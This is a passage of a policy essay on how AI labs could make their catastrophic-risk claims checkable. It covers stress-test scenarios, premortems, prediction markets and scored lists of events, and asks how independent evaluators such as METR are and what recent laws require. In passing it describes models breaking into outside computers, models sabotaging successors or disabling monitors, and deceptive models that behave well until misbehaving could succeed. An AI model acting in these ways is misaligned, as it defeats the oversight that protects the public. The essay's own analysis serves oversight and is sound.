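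Taylor thinks scenarios can't replace a central forecast, because they don't tell readers how likely each outcome is. When there are three, people also tend to assume that the middle one is the forecast. He defends the fan chart by arguing that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there", and he suggests adding guidance on probabilities. The Bank had already provided some of this guidance, since its staff set energy prices in the severe scenario at roughly the 95th percentile implied by option prices. But that scenario also assumed that wages and other prices would respond more strongly than usual, so the percentile applies only to energy prices and not to the scenario as a whole.

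#### Stress tests

Bank regulators go further and require bad scenarios. In a stress test, the regulator describes a severe recession, and the bank's losses in it are estimated loan by loan. Suppose a bank has capital equal to 12% of its risk-weighted assets and the minimum is 4.5%. If it would lose 5 percentage points in the scenario, it would have 7% left and pass. If it would lose 8, it would have 4% left and fail, and it would have to raise capital or pay out less to shareholders. Nobody at the bank has to say that the recession is likely, so an economist who worries about one doesn't have to be the only person predicting it.

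This format fails if the scenario is too mild. In February 2020 the Federal Reserve published a severe scenario in which US unemployment peaked at 10%, but actual unemployment reached 14.7% in April. Regulators may also have reasons to want reassuring results. In July 2010 Ireland's two largest banks passed a European stress test, and by November the country needed an international rescue, mainly because of its banks.

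Required scenarios would suit AI labs well, because a lab can answer a compulsory question without making the damaging admission that a "high" risk rating would involve. A regulator could tell every lab to assume that its best model is trying to sabotage its successor, and ask how long the staff would take to notice. A METR researcher carried out a practical version of this kind of test by playing a misbehaving model inside Anthropic. Another scenario could assume that the biological filters fail for eleven months, as one of Anthropic's partly did.

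A bank can multiply its loans by a loss rate, but a lab has no comparable formula for sabotage, so the lab's answer would depend heavily on judgement unless someone acted the scenario out.

### Imagining the failure in advance

A risk statement can only include scenarios that someone has thought of, and a premortem, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, helps a team think of them. Before starting a project, the team imagines that it has already failed. Each member writes down reasons for the failure independently, then the team reads out all the reasons and changes the plan. The exercise lets people look clever for raising doubts that would otherwise make them look disloyal.

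Klein drew on experiments that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington reported in *Back to the Future* (1989). People gave more explanations, and more concrete ones, when told that an outcome had definitely happened than when it was uncertain. Whether the event was in the past or the future mattered much less. The experiments didn't test whether the explanations correctly predicted real failures, although writers on management often cite the paper as showing that imagined hindsight makes people 30% better at identifying the causes of an outcome.

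Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked students to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. This drop is useful if people start out overconfident, but a premortem would also lower confidence in a good plan.

Anthropic's 2025 list of routes to catastrophe left out break-ins like those of the following summer. In a premortem, staff who were told "our model has broken into a stranger's computer, explain how" might well have suggested a test environment that someone had accidentally connected to the internet. But a premortem doesn't measure how likely each story is, and a vivid story can seem more likely than it is, so the lab still needs a base rate.

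### Correcting with the record of similar projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, recommends taking that base rate from finished projects of the same kind. This lets the planner allow for overspending without identifying what will cause it. The planner works out how far each finished project went over budget, then adds enough to the new budget to bring the chance of overspending down to an acceptable level.

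In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI recommended adding 40% to the budget of a British rail project if the sponsor could accept a 50% chance of an overrun, and 57% if it could accept only a 20% chance. Edinburgh's tram planners had a base estimate of about £255 million, so adding 57% gives about £400 million. The city spent £776 million on a shorter line than it had planned. One overrun doesn't refute a method that allows for overruns in one project out of five, but this one shows that a corrected budget can still be far too low.

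A lab can't correct its estimate of an AI catastrophe in this way, because there is no set of past ones to compare it with, but it can correct its estimates of its own performance. Anthropic gave three "very low" ratings in February 2026 and had raised at least two of them by August. That record is relevant to its next "very low" rating, although three ratings from one company are a tiny sample. Labs could also record how often a safeguard had an unnoticed gap, or how often a second search found incidents that the first had missed. Anyone who thinks the next model is different would then have to explain why.

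### Asking the staff

If employees are more worried than a lab's official report suggests, the lab could ask them for probabilities anonymously and publish the spread of answers. A median of 1% alone would not show that a tenth of the staff had answered 30%. Anonymity made stock analysts less optimistic, though its effects in surveys of economists were much less clear.

An internal prediction market gives employees a reason to think harder. They trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and a third company, which their 2013 draft identifies as Koch Industries. The markets generally forecast better than the companies' own experts. At Ford, the market's mean squared error was 25% lower than the experts', although that difference could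 be due to chance.

Employees' bets at Google did bring bad news to management. The company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for an important project, and employees had bet heavily on that failure. A manager joked at a company meeting about being "shocked and outraged" by the lack of flattery, then changed the hiring plan and filled the post the next quarter.

But Google's markets were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's estimates imply that projects priced at a 50% chance of finishing on time did so only about a quarter of the time. People working on a project, and their friends, were more likely to bet on its success. New employees were also unusually optimistic. When Google's share price rose by 2%, the price of bets on good outcomes rose by three or four percentage points the next day, which suggests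 that mood affected the bets.

The optimism had largely disappeared by the end of the study period, which ran from 2005 to 2007. More experienced and successful traders bet against it, and unsuccessful ones tended to drop out. A lab shouldn't expect prices in the first few months of its own market to be reliable, particularly if its staff own shares that have just risen.

Managers may not want a prediction market's results. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies whose senior managers closed or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. Google never ran markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, partly because the prices could have become inside information. A lab that sells shares to the public would have the same problem with a market on whether its next model is safe to release. The lab should commit in advance to keeping the market open, or readers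 will see only the markets that forecast good outcomes.

Markets also can't price extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the payout. A trader could profit by causing a smaller disaster, so a lab should keep the stakes low and avoid contracts whose outcome a single employee could determine.

### Turning "the risk is low" into 20 claims

Suppose a lab wants to say in January 2027 that the risk from its models is low. It could list 20 events that should be unlikely if this is true, give each a 5% chance of happening by 30 June, and publish the list. Four of the entries might be:

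- One of the lab's models gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers.
- The lab discovers that a filter against biological-weapons requests has had a gap for more than 30 days.
- A search of at least a million old transcripts finds a serious incident that monitors missed.
- A tester playing a misbehaving model disables a monitor, and nobody notices for 24 hours.

If the 5% figures are right, one event should happen on average. The table compares this with what readers should expect if the true chance of each event is 15%, assuming the events are independent.

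| Events by 30 June | If each has a 5% chance | If each has a 15% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 4% |
| One | 38% | 14% |
| Two | 19% | 23% |
| Three or more | 7.5% | 60% |

One event would not embarrass a lab, so the lab could admit it more easily. Three or more would be good evidence that the lab was too optimistic. A reader who had thought 5% and 15% equally plausible should then be 89% confident in 15%. If no events happened, that reader should be 90% confident in 5%. Six months without an event would therefore count in the lab's favour, whereas years without a catastrophe barely test a claim that the risk is "low".

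The calculation holds only if the events are independent. If the 20 events came in four groups of five that always happened together, three or more would occur 18.5% of the time, even with perfect calibration. One badly configured test could easily cause several of the events at once. The lab should choose events with different causes and say which ones it expects to be linked.

A lab could also fill the list with events that almost never happen. This would eventually show, because if the 5% figures were right, there would be less than a 5% chance of three lists in a row with no events. But a lab could still hide one dangerously low estimate among 19 harmlessly high ones, so someone else should choose some of the entries. An outside evaluator would also have to decide which events had happened. And each entry should specify how hard the lab will look for the event, as the one about transcripts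 does, because otherwise the lab could improve its record by not searching.

Events like the first three came to light at Anthropic in the summer of 2026, so they are easy to list now, but the company might not have thought of them in February.

#### Why the list needs a closing date

The lab should settle every claim on 30 June, even if an event happens in January. Settling claims as soon as events happen would create an incentive to overstate the probability of early events, as Hoga and Lehmann describe. They measured this effect on 202 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that awards points for accuracy. Some questions were about events with a fixed date, such as an election. Others were about whether something would happen before a deadline, and the website awarded points as soon as it did.

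When the true chance was 30%, the forecasters said 32.9% on average for events with fixed dates but 36.4% for events that could happen early. When it was 70%, they said about 79% for events that could happen early. The comparison controls for topic and uses the same people for both kinds of question. It can't completely rule out some other bias, but the error went the other way when a question asked whether something would *not* happen, as we would expect if impatience were the cause.

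Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies, all with drawbacks, and prefer fixed dates for most purposes. If the date is too far away, forecasters stop caring about it, so a lab should use several, such as six months, one year and three years. Forecasters also get rewards besides the formal score, because someone whose warning comes true in January will become famous then, regardless of the scoring rules.

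#### What if the catastrophe itself can't be scored?

A critic could accept all of this and still object that people care about gaps in filters only because they want to know the chance of a catastrophe, which no list can measure.

Nuclear regulators have had a similar problem. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening but recovered in time. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made a similar mistake, and part of the core melted. The US regulator has since run a programme that studies such near misses, known as precursors, and estimates how likely each was to end in core damage. These estimates distinguish a precursor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage from a much less alarming one with a chance of 1 in a million.

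Labs could also estimate the chance of each step that leads to a catastrophe. Suppose a lab thinks a catastrophe requires a model to attempt sabotage, the monitors to miss it, and the damage to spread before anyone can stop it. If the chances are 5%, 10% and 1%, the overall chance is 1 in 20,000. Tests and incidents can provide evidence on the first two numbers. If monitors miss half of all staged attempts, the second number is five times too low, and so is the total.

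The third number remains a guess. If it were 50% instead of 1%, the overall risk would be 50 times higher, but the lab's score on precursors would be the same. Precursors also provide no information about routes that aren't on the list, just as a reactor study can estimate every pump's failure rate correctly and still miss the risk from floods. And the lab may fix each precursor without fixing its cause, for example by training a model not to do the specific things that testers look for.

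The worst case is a model that behaves well until misbehaving has a real chance of success. Such a model would produce no precursors, so a lab could have an excellent record right up to the disaster. A good score should therefore reassure readers much more about carelessness and ordinary misbehaviour than about deliberate deception.

A lab should also publish its probability of catastrophe. Nobody can score that number for accuracy, but readers could check whether it is consistent with the lab's other statements. If a lab gives 0.01% for the coming year while its chief executive gives 10% or more for the long run, the lab should say in which years it expects the risk to rise and what it expects to see before then.

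## Who should assess a lab's risk, and who decides what is published

Even checkable claims need an independent outsider to judge them. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more pollution once the plants they audited stopped choosing and paying them. AI labs still choose nearly all their assessors, and they can usually remove material from what the assessors publish.

The table compares the main arrangements that labs and governments had adopted by early December 2026. The White House accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September. The European code of practice is a voluntary guide that labs can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

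| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor may see | Who can redact or delay | What follows from a bad verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, but Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Roughly what an employee sees | Anthropic can redact but not veto | Bad publicity |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | METR takes no fee | Whatever the agreed scope covers | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | Bad publicity |
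| White House accord | The lab | The lab | Not settled | Not settled | Nothing binding |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The lab, if it wants one | The lab | Up to the lab | The lab, for reasons the law lists | Nothing, unless the lab broke the law's rules |
| EU code of practice | The lab, but the EU can also appoint experts | Mostly the lab | Enough for a proper evaluation | The lab, in the public summary | The EU can demand changes or withdraw the model |

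### Assessors inside the labs

METR used to review Anthropic's risk reports on terms that favoured the company. Jurkovic and colleagues assessed the misalignment verdict under terms they had agreed to before Anthropic offered better ones. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

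Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what the evaluators publish. Anthropic can require redactions, but METR may tell readers that material was redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it.

METR's team was small for the job of assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which has thousands of employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about 15 interviews. That is roughly half a year of one person's work.

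Anthropic also influenced which questions METR could answer. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. A cancelled check can hide more than a redaction, because the assessor doesn't see the missing evidence and can't tell readers whether it mattered.

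In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Having four assessors may help, since stock analysts were less biased when more rivals covered the same company. But if the four scopes don't overlap, no assessor will be able to contradict another. A two-month delay could also leave a verdict out of date when it appears, since Anthropic said it had met its threshold for faster progress 88 days after saying it hadn't.

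Anthropic has also hired a much larger evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole probably passes this test, because $200 million a year is about 0.3% of its revenue, but Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, could depend on Anthropic much more. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a frightening report about a leading model could hurt its sales.

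### Most of the key evidence is missing

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about Anthropic's progress, but not most of its best evidence. The missing evidence included intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that this left the public relying on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions, that the details could speed up its rivals, is credible. If Anthropic showed which parts of its research AI had sped up most, rivals could copy its methods, and AI progress would become even faster. But a lab could give the same reason for removing embarrassing evidence, and readers couldn't tell the difference. Someone with no stake in Anthropic or its rivals could check each redaction against the stated reason and publish how many fit it.

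The missing evidence may have made little difference to the headline number, because the public benchmark data supported a similar one. Its absence probably did more to limit readers' understanding of why progress had sped up and whether anything would soon slow it down.

Risk reports can be published without heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw written reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The report was about misalignment, and information about that is less useful to a competitor than a detailed account of how to do research faster. So labs may be able to publish much more about whether their models misbehave than about how quickly the models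 are improving.

#### Who else could read it

A UK parliamentary committee has asked for the full report on Anthropic's progress. Such committees have little practical power over people and companies abroad. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, declined to appear before one in 2018. The US Congress could issue a subpoena, and Mowshowitz thinks it should. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report at all.

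Legislators could read the evidence privately without handing it to Anthropic's rivals, though every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. Attackers also target evaluators: METR's *Updates* disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models from METR and later probed its systems. METR believes they didn't reach anything sensitive.

Anthropic's rules provide two other checks. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, can compel an external review of a risk report. At least 200 staff must also receive the unredacted version. If each had a 1% chance of speaking up about a seriously misleading redaction, independently of the others, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. At 0.1% each, the chance would be 18%. The true figure could be lower still, because these employees work together, sign confidentiality agreements and often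 own shares.

METR revealed the difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates in August. The 200 staff may have raised it internally, but outsiders learned about it because someone outside the company had read both versions.

### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. The essay came out in September, after Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank supervisor works for the government and has legal powers, while Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

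Gyges considers METR's social ties an even more serious problem. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR has only about 35 employees, and Gyges thinks very few of them evaluate models.

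The financial objections are less direct. METR takes no cash from labs, but it accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks could be worth millions of dollars. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

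METR gives a different account of its independence. Donors provide most of its money, and it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It also earns a small income from advising the EU's AI Office. METR promises to disclose any remaining conflicts of interest. During the Anthropic assessment, for example, one team member had discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer. METR reported this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

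METR's rule on donations covers employees but not investors. Its supporters include donors who follow recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first funding round. These ties don't mean the donors want lenient reviews. Many funders of AI risk work invested in Anthropic early because they belonged to a small community that worried about AI before most investors did. Still, an accounting firm would struggle to defend such an arrangement.

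Access is probably a bigger problem than money. METR depends on labs for information much as stock analysts depend on companies' managers, and it has said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

So far METR has seemed willing to offend Anthropic. It publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence in May (METR, 2026) and published the awkward private figures in November. It still accepted Anthropic's risk ratings both times. The ratings may have been right, but a captured evaluator could also have criticised the reasoning and accepted the ratings.

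METR's record suggests that it is a useful reviewer. Gyges is still right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, even though the company has given up its veto over publication. METR hasn't always wanted to be a watchdog, either. It once said that nobody should consider its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude audits, and that the method used in its 2025 review wouldn't hold up if a developer tried to game it. The staffing problem should be easier to fix, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

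### Publishing evidence before auditing claims

An audit requires a definite claim and an agreed way to check it. An accountant can check a company's stated revenue against its invoices and bank records, but there is no agreed way to check that the risk from a model is "low". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, therefore thinks it is too early to focus on auditing. Labs' claims are mostly too imprecise to verify, and no lab's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI.

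Cotra, who works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, recommends that outside investigators behave more like scientists by producing new evidence about the risk and publishing as much of it as they can. Other labs could then copy safety methods that work. Outside scientists, who could be harmed by AI but gain much less from rapid progress, could help set safety standards. Readers could also spot evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to the lab.

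This last benefit partly answers Gyges's objection, because readers who can see the evidence can judge it for themselves and only have to trust that METR isn't lying about what it found. Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to this standard in its investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, although it didn't publish its prompts or code.

Six weeks after Cotra's essay, the report on Anthropic's progress fell well short of the same standard. METR had to choose between publishing a report without most of its best evidence and publishing nothing, and it can't insist on openness while the lab controls access. A law could give it more bargaining power. But some evidence should stay private regardless of the law, such as an unfixed gap in a filter against biological weapons.

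### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on new models before releasing them. Developers must summarise their risk assessments in these reports and say how far outsiders were involved, but they don't have to involve any. Legislators dropped an earlier draft's requirement for annual independent audits from 2030.

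The law also covers models that only the lab's own staff use. This matters because labs use their best models internally for weeks or months before release, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic had one of its Mythos models for at least six weeks before announcing it. Under SB 53, large developers regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

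SB 53 also bans developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Without this exemption, a lab that honestly called a risk low could be punished if an unlikely disaster happened, much like the scientists convicted after the L'Aquila earthquake.

But the ban might not have covered the two misleading statements described earlier. Anthropic's claim that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of 2 matched its central estimate, so it could argue that the claim was reasonable. In its letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed break-ins on a misconfiguration, but those break-ins fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The maximum fine is $1 million per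 violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic brings in every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace.

Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The California attorney general could therefore compare the two versions later, which readers of a voluntary risk report can't do.

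New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The New York law gives labs 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee labs. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

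The EU goes further. Labs that sign its code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to have outsiders evaluate their most powerful models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the lab can't find a qualified evaluator. They give the EU's AI Office a full report on each model and publish a summary only where it would help to manage the risk. The regulator therefore sees much more than California's does, but the public may not. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate of revenue.

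#### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The labs will therefore choose their own auditors, who will start work before anyone has settled what they should check against.

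Three bills in Congress, none of which is law, would give the government more control. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require labs to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside labs and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

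Government evaluators would solve the problem of labs choosing their own assessors. But if a bad verdict could block a model, a lab would have a stronger reason to hide evidence than if it risked only bad publicity. Governments also have their own interests. An administration that wants to stay ahead of China may not welcome a finding that the country's best models are unsafe, just as finance ministries tend not to forecast large deficits. A regulator is more likely to be candid if its staff have secure jobs and can publish without a minister's permission.

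### Employees who disagree with the verdict

Employees often know about a problem before any assessor does. SB 53 protects workers responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

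These protections don't cover everyone with relevant knowledge. They may exclude engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety and employees who go to journalists, as many of Mills's sources did. They are also better suited to an employee who has found a disabled safeguard than to one who thinks the risk is 10% when the official report implies 1%, because a different forecast may not count as a specific danger.

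EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but they are similarly limited because an overly optimistic estimate isn't necessarily a breach. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect workers across the United States. A lab could deal with disagreements about forecasts more easily by publishing its staff's anonymous estimates, since nobody would have to accuse the company of anything.

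### How liability and disclosure can backfire

Suppose a lab's staff privately estimate a risk at between 0.5% and 5%. If the lab publishes "1%" and something goes wrong, a lawyer can ask why it ignored the 5%. If the lab publishes "low", the lawyer will find it much harder to show that the statement was misleading. A ban on misleading statements could therefore lead labs to describe risks vaguely instead of publishing numbers.

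Anthropic's warning that its technology "could" pose a catastrophic risk already reads this way. But Nelson and Pritchard found in *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) that US companies facing a higher risk of lawsuits disclosed more risk factors, updated them more and described them more readably. Those companies mostly described ordinary business risks in words, so the result may not extend to numerical estimates of a catastrophe. A law could reduce the danger by requiring a number and protecting any lab that calculated it honestly, even if the number turned out to be wrong.

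Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in jars that held about $18. Advisers who had seen the jars more closely gave them suggestions. Advisers who were paid more when the guess was too high suggested about $20 on average if guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their guesses were worse than those of guessers who didn't know.

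Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected people to discount their advice, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned. A lab that admits its commercial interests at the start of its risk report could feel similarly free to be optimistic. METR's conflicts are weaker than those in the experiment, since nobody pays it more for a lower risk rating.

Disclosure works better when advisers can get rid of the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who had to disclose conflicts often avoided them so they would have nothing to disclose. METR could avoid the conflict created by job offers from labs by barring staff from working for a lab for a year or two after assessing it. Its dependence on labs for access would be much harder to avoid, because only the labs or a government can change that.
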